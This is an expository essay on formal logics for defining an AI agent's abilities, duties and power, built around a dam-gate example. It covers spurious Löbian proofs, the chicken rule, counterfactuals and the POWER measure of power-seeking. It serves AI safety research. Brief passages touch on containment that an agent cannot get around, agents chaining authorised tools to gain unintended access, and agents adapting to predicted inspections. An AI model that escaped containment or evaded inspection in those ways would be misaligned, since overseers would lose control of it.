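To express what is missing, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, use a knowledge operator *K*. *K*A is true if A holds in every situation that the agent can't distinguish from the actual one. The situations here differ in the code of the safe, and the agent can make the same thousand entries in each. Two formulas that look alike now come apart:

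*K*◇[α]A: the agent knows that some action of its own would bring about A.

◇*K*[α]A: the agent can take an action of which it knows that it brings about A.

The plain [α] is shorthand for the Chellas operator. In the safe example, the first formula is true, but the second is false because any code the agent enters fails in 999 of the 1,000 situations it must consider.

This difference determines how many agents a limit on ability would rule out. Without *K*, a program that prints random characters "can" print any password or any recipe for a poison, since some sequence of characters is the right one, so almost every machine with a text output would fail a test for dangerous ability. If the test uses ◇*K*[α]A, only agents that could do harm on purpose would fail.

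How an agent's options are described can change which one a calculation of expected value recommends. In Schwarz (2020), *Objects of Choice*, a person faces two berries and knows that one is a harmless blueberry and the other a poisonous tutsan berry, but not which is which. One of her available decisions would result in her eating the blueberry, but if "eat the blueberry" is listed as an option, the calculation will recommend it without accounting for the risk of poison. The same would happen if an agent's list included "open the safe" instead of the thousand codes the agent could try. Schwarz proposes two conditions, which he considers appealing but doesn't claim to prove. Every option should be something the agent can make true through some available decision, and every available decision should be among the options. In a proof about the gate, the first condition rules out impossible options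 such as "divert the storm", which the agent could otherwise be blamed for not taking. The second prevents the omission of options such as "release fully", which would hide the danger.

### Plans and coalitions

A safe that allows unlimited attempts is a different matter. If the agent enters 000, then 001, and so on up to 999, it opens the safe whatever the code is, and it knows this in advance. No single action does the job, but the plan does. Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, can express claims about such plans. It extends coalition logic, which concerns a single step by a group of agents *C*:

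*s* ⊨ ⟨*C*⟩φ if and only if *C* has a joint action that leads from state *s* to a state where φ holds, whatever the other agents do

The pattern is the same as in STIT ability, which requires an action that succeeds whatever else happens. But a formula of coalition logic is true or false at a state, before anyone has acted, and doesn't record which action the agents then take. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, warns against confusing what a coalition can ensure with what it does. ATL is therefore good for measuring what an agent could achieve over time, while STIT is better for writing a condition on its conduct. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, add that ATL has no built-in notion of obligation.

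Wang studies the negation, ¬⟨*C*⟩φ, which he reads as "*C* is unable to ensure φ". He argues that safety guarantees are claims of this kind, since people trust a containment mechanism because the system inside is unable to get around it. But the inability he defines is weaker than such trust requires. If the owner of the safe sets a new code at the same moment as the agent types its guess, the agent is unable to ensure that the safe opens, because some code would defeat any guess. Yet the owner can't ensure that the safe stays shut, because the agent may guess whatever code the owner sets. If the owner picks codes at random, the agent gets in about once in a thousand tries with a three-digit code and once in ten with a one-digit code, but it is unable to ensure that the safe opens, in Wang's sense, in both cases.

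Wang states that a coalition's inability to ensure φ doesn't give its opponents the ability to ensure the opposite. A dam owner who wants a guarantee against flooding should therefore ask for proof that the opponents can prevent a flood, or that no open history contains one. Agents who can't ensure an outcome individually may also be able to ensure it together. If the town has two dams upstream and floods only when both release fully, neither gate agent can ensure a flood alone, but together they can.

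### Options as a matrix

The table of actions and weather is already an example of a *Cartesian frame*. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define one as a triple *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is the set of the agent's acts, *E* is the set of states of the environment, and the operation · assigns a possible world *a*·*e* to each act *a* and state *e*. If *W* is the set of possible worlds, a property is a subset *S* of *W*. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends such frames to many agents and gives the definitions that matter here. For one agent they are

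Ensure(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : ∃*a* ∈ *A*, ∀*e* ∈ *E*, *a*·*e* ∈ *S*}

Prevent(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : ∃*a* ∈ *A*, ∀*e* ∈ *E*, *a*·*e* ∉ *S*}

A property is ensurable if some row of the matrix lies entirely inside it, and preventable if some row lies entirely outside it. An agent that can do both controls the property. The gate agent controls whether the town floods, since the town stays dry in every outcome of one row and floods in every outcome of another. It doesn't control whether the day's value is 10, because it can prevent that by holding but no row guarantees it. The many-agent paper also defines a weaker notion, *manageability*, for what an agent can ensure provided that the others behave in particular ways with a certainty θ. Under this notion, the darts champion would again have something like ability.

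Frames also make it possible to compare agents. A *morphism* from *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) to *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆) consists of a function *g* from *A* to *B* and a function *h* in the opposite direction, from *F* to *E*, such that

*a*·*h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*)⋆*f* for every act *a* in *A* and state *f* in *F*

Whatever the agent of *C* can ensure, the agent of *D* can then ensure too. If *a* keeps the world inside *S* in every state of *E*, then *g*(*a*)⋆*f* equals *a*·*h*(*f*) and so lies in *S* for every *f*. Garrabrant and his co-authors give the example of a driver choosing between a seaside road, worth 1, 5 or 7 to her in rain, cloud or sun, and a highway worth 5 in any weather. She can ensure at least 5. When she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, there is a morphism from the old frame to the new one, and she can now ensure 6. New options never remove anything an agent could ensure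 before, including harmful outcomes such as floods.

**The same machine has different options depending on where one draws the line between agent and environment.** Suppose the gate controller consists of a planner, which orders an action, and a relay, which can turn an order for a full release into a slow one. Suppose first that the planner is the agent and the relay is part of its environment. In normal weather, the row "order a full release" then has a flood in the column where the relay lets the order through and a dry town in the column where it doesn't, so the planner can't ensure a flood. If the agent is instead the planner and relay together, it has a row in which the planner orders a full release and the relay lets it through. Every column of that row has a flood, so this agent can ensure one, although the machine is the same. The planner could therefore satisfy a definition that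 limits what an agent can ensure while the whole controller violates it, so the definition has to specify which of them it applies to. If the planner can rewire the relay, only the wider boundary makes sense.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the planner in such a case as a *subagent*, as a sales department is a subagent of a corporation. They also treat an agent that has committed itself to something as a subagent of its earlier self, which had more options. For example, a gate agent that irrevocably gives up full releases on Monday can no longer flood the town with one on Tuesday.

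The matrix also depends on timing. If the weather report arrives before the agent acts, the matrix has a row for each of the nine policies instead of each of the three actions. The agent can then ensure that water stays in the reservoir in normal weather and the town stays dry in a storm, which none of the three actions at dawn guarantees. The number of rows means little by itself, because two levers that open the gate equally far give duplicate rows, which the theory counts as one act. Whether rows are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds contain. If they record only "dry" or "flood", holding and releasing slowly are the same act at a dam that never sees a storm.

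### What the agent ought to do

None of these formulas ranks one action above another. Horty added a ranking to STIT by giving every history a number for its value. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's version of his definition, one action is at least as good as another if it does at least as well against each combination of what the other agents may do. If the reverse isn't also true, it *dominates* the other. An action is *optimal* if no other action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A:

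*m*/*h* ⊨ ⊙[α cstit: A] if and only if *L* ⊆ |A|ₘ for every *L* in Optimal(α, *m*)

With the weather as the other agent, a slow release is worth 10 in normal weather and 0 in a storm, while holding is worth 0 and −100. A slow release also beats a full release in both conditions, so it is the only optimal action, and the gate agent ought to see to it that the town stays dry. Lyon and van Berkel define permission as the dual of this "ought" operator, so A is permitted if at least one optimal action leaves A possible. A slow release rules out flooding, so the gate agent isn't permitted to flood the town, although it is able to.

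Ignorance also complicates what an agent ought to do, as Horty showed with puzzles about a hidden coin. An agent may bet on heads, bet on tails or abstain. A correct bet wins €10, a wrong one wins nothing, and abstaining pays €5. The only optimal action is to bet on the side that is facing up, so the agent knows it ought to gamble, even though gambling risks a certain €5. When abstaining pays nothing, the agent knows that it ought to *win*, but it can't knowingly do so. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore define a *subjective* ought, which compares actions across all the situations the agent can't tell apart. In the €5 puzzle no action dominates another, so the duty to gamble disappears. If abstaining pays €10, the agent ought to abstain. If abstaining pays nothing, the agent has a duty to bet but no duty to win.

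Even under the subjective ought, a small gain can cancel a duty to avoid a much larger loss. Suppose that in a dry year, holding back water in normal weather is worth 20 instead of 0. Holding then beats a slow release by 10 in normal weather but does worse in a storm, where it risks a loss of 100. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal. Since holding doesn't guarantee a dry town, the agent has no duty to keep the town dry.

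One remedy is to weight the outcome in each kind of weather by its probability. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, define a further kind of ought in terms of the actions with the highest expected value given what the agent believes. Their example is an anaesthetist whose patient dies because the chart wrongly indicates an empty stomach. Given her justified beliefs, she did what she ought to have done. At the dam, if the agent believes that a storm comes on one day in ten, a slow release averages 9 and holding averages 8, so the agent again ought to keep the town dry. At one day in twenty, the averages are 9.5 and 14, so the agent ought to hold, which floods the town about one day in twenty. The formula handles these numbers correctly, so if people regard that result as monstrous, either −100 was the wrong value for a flood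 or a flood shouldn't have been given a numerical value.

The most practical trial of the dominance ought has been in driving. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used it to formalise part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel that would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them. They could then derive consequences of the rules, including that the rules allow a car to facilitate an accident. Ordinary logic of necessity would not work here. If "the car ought to stay in its lane" meant "necessarily, the car stays in its lane", it would follow that the car does stay, and a violation would be a contradiction, from which one could infer anything. With Horty's logic, one can still derive what a car ought to do after a violation. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2020 paper, a car stuck behind a slower one ought to stay behind it, because passing means driving into oncoming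 traffic. If it pulls out anyway, it acquires a new duty to get back into its lane.

They also wrote a program that checks whether a model of a car has a given duty, and ran it on a highway-driving controller from the literature. A positive result doesn't prove that the car drives well, because a car can have a duty without fulfilling it. Lyon and van Berkel later built a procedure that takes any formula of this kind of logic and returns either a proof or a counterexample. They use it to find an agent's duties, to test whether an intended choice complies with them, and to test whether the agent can fulfil them all together. This is consistent with Jilk's result that no algorithm can judge every program, because the procedure receives a description of choices and duties rather than an agent's code. It may still take very long, because deciding formulas about several agents is NEXPTIME-complete,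 and the known algorithms for such problems need time exponential in the length of the formula or worse.

### Ability and authority

Written rules differ both from what an agent can do and from what would be best. In *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026) model ability and institutional power separately. *Ability* is what an agent can physically do in the present state of a process. *Institutional power* is the authority, granted by law or by an organisation, to change matters such as ownership by acting. It differs slightly from permission, which concerns whether an act breaks a duty, but both raise the problem that the rules may stop matching what the system lets an agent do.

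Marino and his co-authors consider an owner who hands goods to a broker to sell. A broker who goes bankrupt loses the authority to sell under the rules, but the goods are still on the shelf and the broker, once instructed, can still sell them. If the broker sells the goods first, the authority remains but there is nothing left to sell. If a creditor seizes the goods after the owner has told the broker to sell, the broker has a duty that can't be fulfilled. Marino et al. prove that the set of abilities reachable in their model doesn't depend on the rules. Removing an ability that no authority supports requires changing the machinery, while cancelling an authority that nobody can use requires changing the rules. They connect this to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, as a case in which agents may chain authorised tools together to gain access that the designers never intended.

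The proof is short because the model assumes that its rules only record what agents do and never stop an action. The rules therefore can't affect what is possible. In the dam example, a town council's ban on full releases removes no rows from the table, while a steel bolt removes one. An agent may read the ban and obey it, which changes its choices but not its abilities.

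## Finding the options of an agent whose program is known

Like the steel bolt, the agent's own program seems to remove rows from the gate's table. It leaves only one, because a deterministic program returns exactly one action for a given input. Suppose the gate runs a program that always releases fully, the town floods in a storm, and someone asks whether the agent could have prevented it. Anyone with the program's text can prove that it doesn't release slowly, so the obvious answer, that a slow release would have kept the town dry, is about something that can't happen.

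Ordinary logic handles such statements badly. Proofs normally express "if P, then Q" as P → Q, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. When P is false, P → Q is true whatever Q is, and logicians call it *vacuously* true. Let A be the action that the program returns in the storm and U the value of the result. Since A is a full release, all three of these are true:

A = slow → U = 0

A = slow → U = −100

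A = slow → U = 1,000,000

Suppose a friendliness condition excuses a flood if every other action would also have flooded the town. The second line and a similar one for holding then excuse the program. If the condition instead rules out an agent whenever another action would have had a better result, it rules out even the program that releases slowly in a storm, because "if it had held, the value would have been 1,000,000" is true of that program.

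The gate's table gives sensible answers because it treats the action as an input and leaves the program out. This works for a single gate on a single river, but not when something else in the world depends on the same program, such as a copy at another gate or a person who has read its code. The world model then has to include the program, so considering an action the program doesn't take again means reasoning from a false premise.

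### "Could", "would" and "should"

Many programs choose an action in three stages. They start with a list of actions (what the agent "could" do), estimate a payoff for each (what "would" happen), and select the action with the highest estimate (what the agent "should" do). Chess programs and scheduling software work like this, and people roughly do too. A thermostat reliably changes the temperature of a room without going through these stages.

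A deterministic program runs through one fixed sequence of steps, and we merely describe some of those steps as examining alternatives, so we can't explain the success of such programs by saying that they face several real possibilities and pick the best. Having the three stages, "could", "would" and "should", doesn't guarantee good results either. A gate program that assigns −500 to a slow release has all three, and it holds in a storm. Success must therefore depend on some property of the estimates, but it is hard to say which, since all but one of them are about events that will never happen. In chess the rules provide the answer, because they give the position that follows each legal move, but an AI in charge of a dam has no such rules for the world.

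One reply is that the alternatives aren't impossible from the agent's point of view, because it hasn't yet worked out what it will do. This is true of many agents, but it makes "could" depend on the agent's ignorance. A person checking a program for friendliness doesn't share that ignorance, because she can run the program and see what it returns. We also can't define a program's options as the ones it lists. The program that always releases fully has no list, so it would have no options, and nobody could fault it for neglecting one.

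### An agent that searches for proofs

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev showed how an agent can reason about actions it won't take, even when it knows its entire program. He considered a deterministic world program that calls a deterministic agent program and returns a payoff. The agent has the source code of both.

His example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A player sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if an accurate predictor has forecast that the player will take it alone, and otherwise it is empty. In Slepnev's version, the world program makes the forecast by running the agent. If A = 1 means taking the opaque box and A = 2 means taking both, the world program computes

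Box = 1,000,000 if A = 1, and 0 if A = 2

U = Box if A = 1, and Box + 1,000 if A = 2

The agent searches all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "A = *a* → U = *u*" and returns the action from the theorem with the largest *u*. Substituting 1 for A in both lines gives A = 1 → U = 1,000,000. Substituting 2 for A leaves the box empty and gives A = 2 → U = 1,000. Both proofs are short, and neither requires the agent's text. The agent returns 1 and receives the million.

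The agent's choice determines which one of these theorems has a true premise. Returning 1 makes "A = 1" true, so the theorem that led the agent to return 1 also gives its actual payoff. The other theorem is vacuously true, which does no harm. Suppose the agent had also found a proof that A = 2 → U = 5,000,000. It would then have returned 2 and received 1,000, so the premise would have been true and the conclusion false. If the agent's axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only truths, no such proof exists.

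A commenter asked why the agent can't follow this reasoning itself, conclude that it won't take both boxes, and so run into the problem of vacuous implications after all. It can't because the reasoning assumes that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The agent has to be ignorant of its choice, because if it could prove early in its search that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action pays any amount it likes, and it would take that action.

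Slepnev called this a workable concept of "could", but it explains only what an agent could do from that agent's own point of view. He wrote that if one agent reasons about another in the same way, "it will fail miserably". This restriction matters a great deal for friendliness.

### True statements that mislead

It matters that Slepnev's agent relies on what it can prove and not simply on what is true. One commenter on his post imagined an agent that instead uses a separate function to estimate the probability of each implication, and then maximises expected value. Suppose the utility is 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for any other action, and the function assigns 99 per cent probability to both "A = 1 → U = 1" and "A = 2 → U = 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both implications are true, the first because its premise is false and the second because it describes what happened,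 so the function would score very well if graded by how often its confident claims are true. A reply in the discussion suggested that the distinction between truth and provability is "actually the heart of decision theory".

The same thing can happen at the dam. During a storm, a gate agent believes that holding is worth −100 and that a slow release is worth −200, so it holds. Both beliefs are true when read as implications. It is therefore not enough for a friendliness condition to require that an agent want the right things and believe only true conditionals about its actions, because this agent meets both requirements and still floods the town.

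### The five-and-ten problem

Provability doesn't protect every agent from a bad choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The world program pays whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "A = 5 → U = *x*, and A = 10 → U = *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time, the agent always takes the $5, even though the procedure looks safe because five dollars is less than ten.

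The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it proves P. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the sentence "A = 5 → U = 5, and A = 10 → U = 0". The argument is as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds a proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
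3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
4. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves this conditional.
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The agent avoids the $10 because it has proved that the $10 would bring nothing, and it can prove this only because it avoids the $10. More thinking doesn't help, because every step of the proof is valid.

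The same argument can lead the agent to flood the town. Suppose that in a storm the gate agent holds if it can prove that holding has a higher value than a slow release, and otherwise releases slowly. Suppose it also considers −200 as a possible value, for a burst dam. It then proves "if I hold, −100, and if I release slowly, −200" by the six steps above, and holds. The argument would fail if the lowest value it considered were −100, because the spurious value has to be lower than the real value of the bad action.

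*question issue with the 5 10 problem*, a post on LessWrong, objects to the claim that if the agent proves P, it takes the $5. The post accepts that the claim sounds reasonable but disputes that the agent could prove it, and suggests that "the agent proves P" is ambiguous. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) makes clear that there is a real gap here, because even if a proof exists, the agent may find something else first. If an agent stops at the first value it finds for each action, the Löbian argument needs the further premise that the spurious proof comes first, and the agent has to know this about its own search. The objection therefore works against some agents, but not the one above. That agent takes the $5 if it finds any proof with *x* greater than *y*, so the order doesn't matter as long as the search is long enough.

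Slepnev found a version in 2012 that another program could exploit. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the agent receives a proof from the other program, checks that it is valid, and takes whatever action the proof shows to be best. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The other program looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that all others yield at most 5. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent verifies it, takes action 1, and gets 5.

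More worryingly, Slepnev points out that this can happen by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The genuine proof that the other action is better then gets longer, while the spurious one stays about the same length because it doesn't need to include the calculation. An agent that looks first where it expects short proofs may find the spurious one. If the long calculation ends in a payment of 0 instead of 10, the same agent may take the right action for a spurious reason, and nobody could tell from its behaviour.

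Perhaps one could recognise a spurious implication by its proof, for example by rejecting "if P, then Q" when its shortest proof works by disproving P. When someone suggested a test of this kind, Slepnev replied that he could defeat it by tweaking the formal system so that some proofs become longer than others. Garrabrant's informal conjecture also used proof length to identify the right counterfactual, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a case in which it gives the wrong one.

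### Playing chicken with the universe

A more successful repair is to make the agent unpredictable to its own axioms. Slepnev published it in 2011 in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* and credited the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. UDT is *updateless decision theory*, a proposal by Wei Dai on which an agent follows the policy that would have seemed best before it observed anything. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that can tell whether any program ever stops. Such a device can also tell whether a statement has a proof of any length, so the agent no longer needs a limit on its search. Let S be a formal system, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. The agent does the following:

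1. If S proves that A ≠ *a* for some action *a*, return *a* immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, find a value *u* such that S proves A = *a* → U = *u*. If some action has no such value, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest value.

The first step is the "chicken rule", named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If the axioms ever prove that the agent won't do something, the agent does it, which makes the axioms wrong.

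Two lemmas show that this agent takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. First, S proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. Both follow from the text of the world program alone. Second, S proves no other value for either action. Suppose it also proved A = 1 → U = 42. Then A = 1 would imply that U is both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would prove A ≠ 1. The agent would then return 1 by the first step of its program, so S would have proved a falsehood, which can't happen if S is sound. The agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1. The same argument rules out a spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem.

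Benson-Tilsen asked whether some less peculiar rule would also work. He studied agents that test possible values for each action in a known order and keep the first one they can prove. Suppose that in normal weather the gate agent chooses between holding, worth 0, and releasing slowly, worth 10. It tests −100 first for a slow release and 0 first for holding. If the axioms proved that the agent doesn't release slowly, the agent would prove the vacuous value −100 for a slow release and hold. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore do prove that it doesn't release slowly, and it holds. Now suppose it tests the highest value, 10, first for both actions. A proof that it doesn't release slowly would now give a slow release the value 10 and lead the agent to release slowly, so the self-fulfilling argument fails. Benson-Tilsen proved that, for agents of this kind, testing the best conceivable value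 first is the only order that guarantees the best action in every case, and this amounts to playing chicken.

He still found the rule unsatisfactory, because the agent deliberately sabotages its own self-knowledge. It isn't clear that an agent able to edit its program would keep the rule. The rule also translates poorly to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one existing framework this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitely small value. Slepnev also admitted that his agent gives up if any action lacks a provable value, which often happens in games between players who aren't alike.

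The chicken rule also interferes with proofs of friendliness. Under its first step, the gate agent releases fully if S proves that it won't, so a proof in S that the agent never floods the town would trigger the flood. So if S is sound, it contains no such proof, even though the agent releases slowly. People can still prove the agent safe in a stronger system that adds the assumption that S is sound. That proof relies on an assumption that S can't prove, a difficulty that also arises when an agent has to trust a successor program.

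The chicken rule also doesn't help anyone who inspects a different program. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a policy that provably leads to each one, and names the first policy it finds as the best. This works when an agent uses the procedure on itself, for the same reason the chicken rule works. But it can fail when applied to the gate program that always releases fully. On a normal day, the best outcome is 10. If holding is the first policy the procedure checks, it finds a proof of "A = hold → U = 10", because the program provably doesn't hold. It then names holding as the best option, although a slow release is better. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example and ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

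### Conditional probabilities and experiments

The inspector might read "if it had released slowly" as a conditional probability instead of an implication. For a program that she knows never releases slowly, this gives

P(flood | slow) = P(flood and slow) / P(slow) = 0/0

which is undefined. She could allow for a small chance that a hardware fault makes the gate release slowly anyway. The formula then gives a number, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose the gate releases slowly only when lightning has damaged the controller, and that lightning usually destroys the flood barriers too. A slow release is then strong evidence of a flood, although it does nothing to cause one. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with an agent that always takes the left path because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. They add that a little uncertainty doesn't stop spurious proofs.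 An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can find the usual bad proof within that 95 per cent.

Someone who knows how an agent reads such evidence can blackmail it. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a trading agent will lose $150 million if a certain company has a scandal. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict what the agent will do. She sends a demand for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Once the agent receives the demand, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so it expects to lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses. An agent that chooses by conditional probabilities therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there was a scandal.

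One can also make the agent try every action occasionally and learn from the results, a method called *epsilon-exploration*. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes it as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant note that it works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to experiment. Even then, the agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a policy. In their example, a security guard whose employer can read his intentions might get away with one random theft, but nobody would hire a guard who planned to steal. Experiments are also a poor way to learn about disasters, since a gate agent that tried a full release on one random day in a thousand would flood the town about once every three years.

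### Replacing the agent's output

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of *causal intervention* avoids these problems by changing the model. One draws a graph with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. To find out what an action would do, one cuts the arrows into the action's node, sets the node to that action, and works out what follows. In the storm, this means disconnecting the gate from its program, setting it to a slow release, and working out what happens downstream. The town stays dry, so the program that always releases fully is no longer justified. In the blackmail case, intervening on the payment doesn't affect whether there is a scandal, so refusing comes out better. The gate's table is in effect a list of the results of such interventions.

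The method gives wrong answers when the program affects the world in more than one place. Suppose the reservoir has two gates, each run by a copy of the same program, and that in a storm the town stays dry only if both release water slowly. The program returns "hold", and the town floods. If we change one gate to a slow release and leave the other alone, the town still floods, so by this method neither copy is at fault. But if the program had returned "release slowly", both gates would have opened and the town would have stayed dry.

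Soares and Fallenstein show the same effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. When the players are identical deterministic programs, an intervention on one leaves the other's probability of cooperating at some fixed *p*, so the expected payoff is 2*p* for cooperating and 2*p* + 1 for defecting. Defecting looks better whatever *p* is, so both programs defect and get 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

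Many decision theorists accept the result and hold that defecting is rational, since it gives the defector a better outcome whatever the other player does. Soares and Fallenstein agree that someone who can reprogram one copy after the copying is done should make it defect, but they disagree when someone is writing the program that both copies will run. The answer for friendliness likewise depends on what the definition is used to evaluate. An engineer repairing one gate wants to know what that gate does while the other stays as it is, whereas an inspector deciding whether to approve the program for both gates has to consider changing both.

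Nesov shows in *Controlling Constant Programs* that replacing every call to the agent in the world program with the action under consideration isn't enough to fix this if a predictor runs a different program that computes the same output. In his version of Newcomb's problem, only the final choice visibly calls the agent, which returns 1 to take only the opaque box or 2 to take both. Suppose the agent and the predictor both return 1, so the opaque box is full. Replacing the visible call with 2 gives 1,001,000, as though the agent could take both boxes and still get the million. If both return 2, replacing the call with 1 gives 0 instead of 1,000. Either way, taking both boxes looks better by 1,000, yet an agent that does so gets 1,000 and one that doesn't gets 1,000,000. Slepnev's agent avoids this mistake if it can prove that the two programs return the same output, because it then finds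 the connection without being told.

Nesov credits Anna Salamon with describing the problem of which dependencies to include. There are at least three places to intervene. Intervening on the action leaves every prediction unchanged. Intervening on the agent's circuitry also changes the forecast of a predictor that scans the circuitry, but not the behaviour of a copy on another machine. Intervening on the output of the computation changes every device that runs it. The last is right for the two gates, and Soares and Fallenstein prefer it, but they say that nobody has a satisfactory way of constructing the graph. One would have to recognise the same algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code, and handle partial dependence, such as an opponent that copies the agent 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

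A single node for the action may also leave out relevant effects of choosing it. A real controller gives off heat as it computes, and some choices take more computation than others. Suppose that working out a carefully timed release overheats the controller and jams the gate. An intervention that sets the gate to that release skips the computation and its heat, so the model predicts a success that no version of the program could achieve.

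### Agents inside the world they model

Demski and Garrabrant trace these failures to the assumption that an agent stands outside its environment. They compare Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Alexei presses buttons and gets pictures back, so he can treat the game as a function and look for the best input. Emmy has no such function, because her choice is itself a fact about her world. They call agents like Emmy *embedded*. An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. A Cartesian frame treats acts and environments as separate, so it describes an agent like Alexei.

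The best-known ideal agent, AIXI, is also like Alexei. Proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, it considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI isn't computable, so no environment it considers can contain it. It therefore can't have the five-and-ten problem, or any other problem that arises when an agent appears in its own world model.

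Demski and Garrabrant point out that people easily find the right answer to these problems because they look at them from outside. Asking how a different agent would do in the same situation requires having already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and they call this division "most of the work". They take seriously the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals. Still, people reliably choose ten dollars over five, and nobody can yet fully explain how.

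Unlike Emmy, an inspector at the dam doesn't have to find the agent from inside the model, because she can mark the places where its program runs and substitute another action in all of them. She loses this advantage if the agent can predict her inspection and adapt to it, because her own behaviour then also depends on the program.

Recent proposals make such dependencies explicit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that game theory normally evaluates a change in one player's policy by keeping the others fixed, which is inaccurate if the policies are related. It instead uses a probability distribution that describes how the policies depend on one another. An *embedded equilibrium* is a set of policies that are best responses to one another under this distribution. Mutual cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma can be such an equilibrium. *A causal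 modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) keeps Pearl's approach but judges a decision theory by what would happen if someone enforced it across a whole population, for example through education. It proposes a theory in which agents maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility, and this theory is optimal by that measure under certain assumptions. An inspector who changes both gates at once is using a similar test.

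Suppose the inspector isn't sure that the second gate runs the same program, and thinks it will match the first with probability *r* and otherwise hold. A slow release at the first gate then has an expected value of −100(1 − *r*), while holding has a value of −100. The program gives up a certain rescue by holding if *r* is 1, but loses nothing by holding if *r* is 0. The program text and the water levels are the same in both cases, so the world model has to specify *r* before anyone can judge the program.

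## Measuring power apart from its use

Once an inspector has worked out where each action would lead, she may want a single number for how much the agent could do. This measure of power should depend on the agent's options, not on which one its program selects. Two agents that control the same gate should therefore get the same score, even if one always floods the town and the other never does.

### The average best result

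Much of the later work builds on a definition by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. A *reward function* R gives every state a number and represents one goal the agent might have. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γᵗ of its value, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. Let V∗(*s*, γ) be the largest discounted total that any policy can expect from state *s*. Then

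POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, so that the number doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the weather at the dam is always normal, and each day the agent can move to any of three states: a full reservoir, a useful flow, or a flooded town. Each state has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These draws represent all the goals an agent might have, so the town's own values of 0, 10 and −100 are not used. For any draw, the best policy is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there, so the agent's power is the average of the highest of three draws. The highest of *n* draws is below *x* with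 probability *x*ⁿ, which gives an average of *n*/(*n* + 1), or 3/4 for three states. Power falls to 2/3 if the steel bolt prevents a full release, leaving two states, and to 1/2 if the gate is stuck shut, leaving one.

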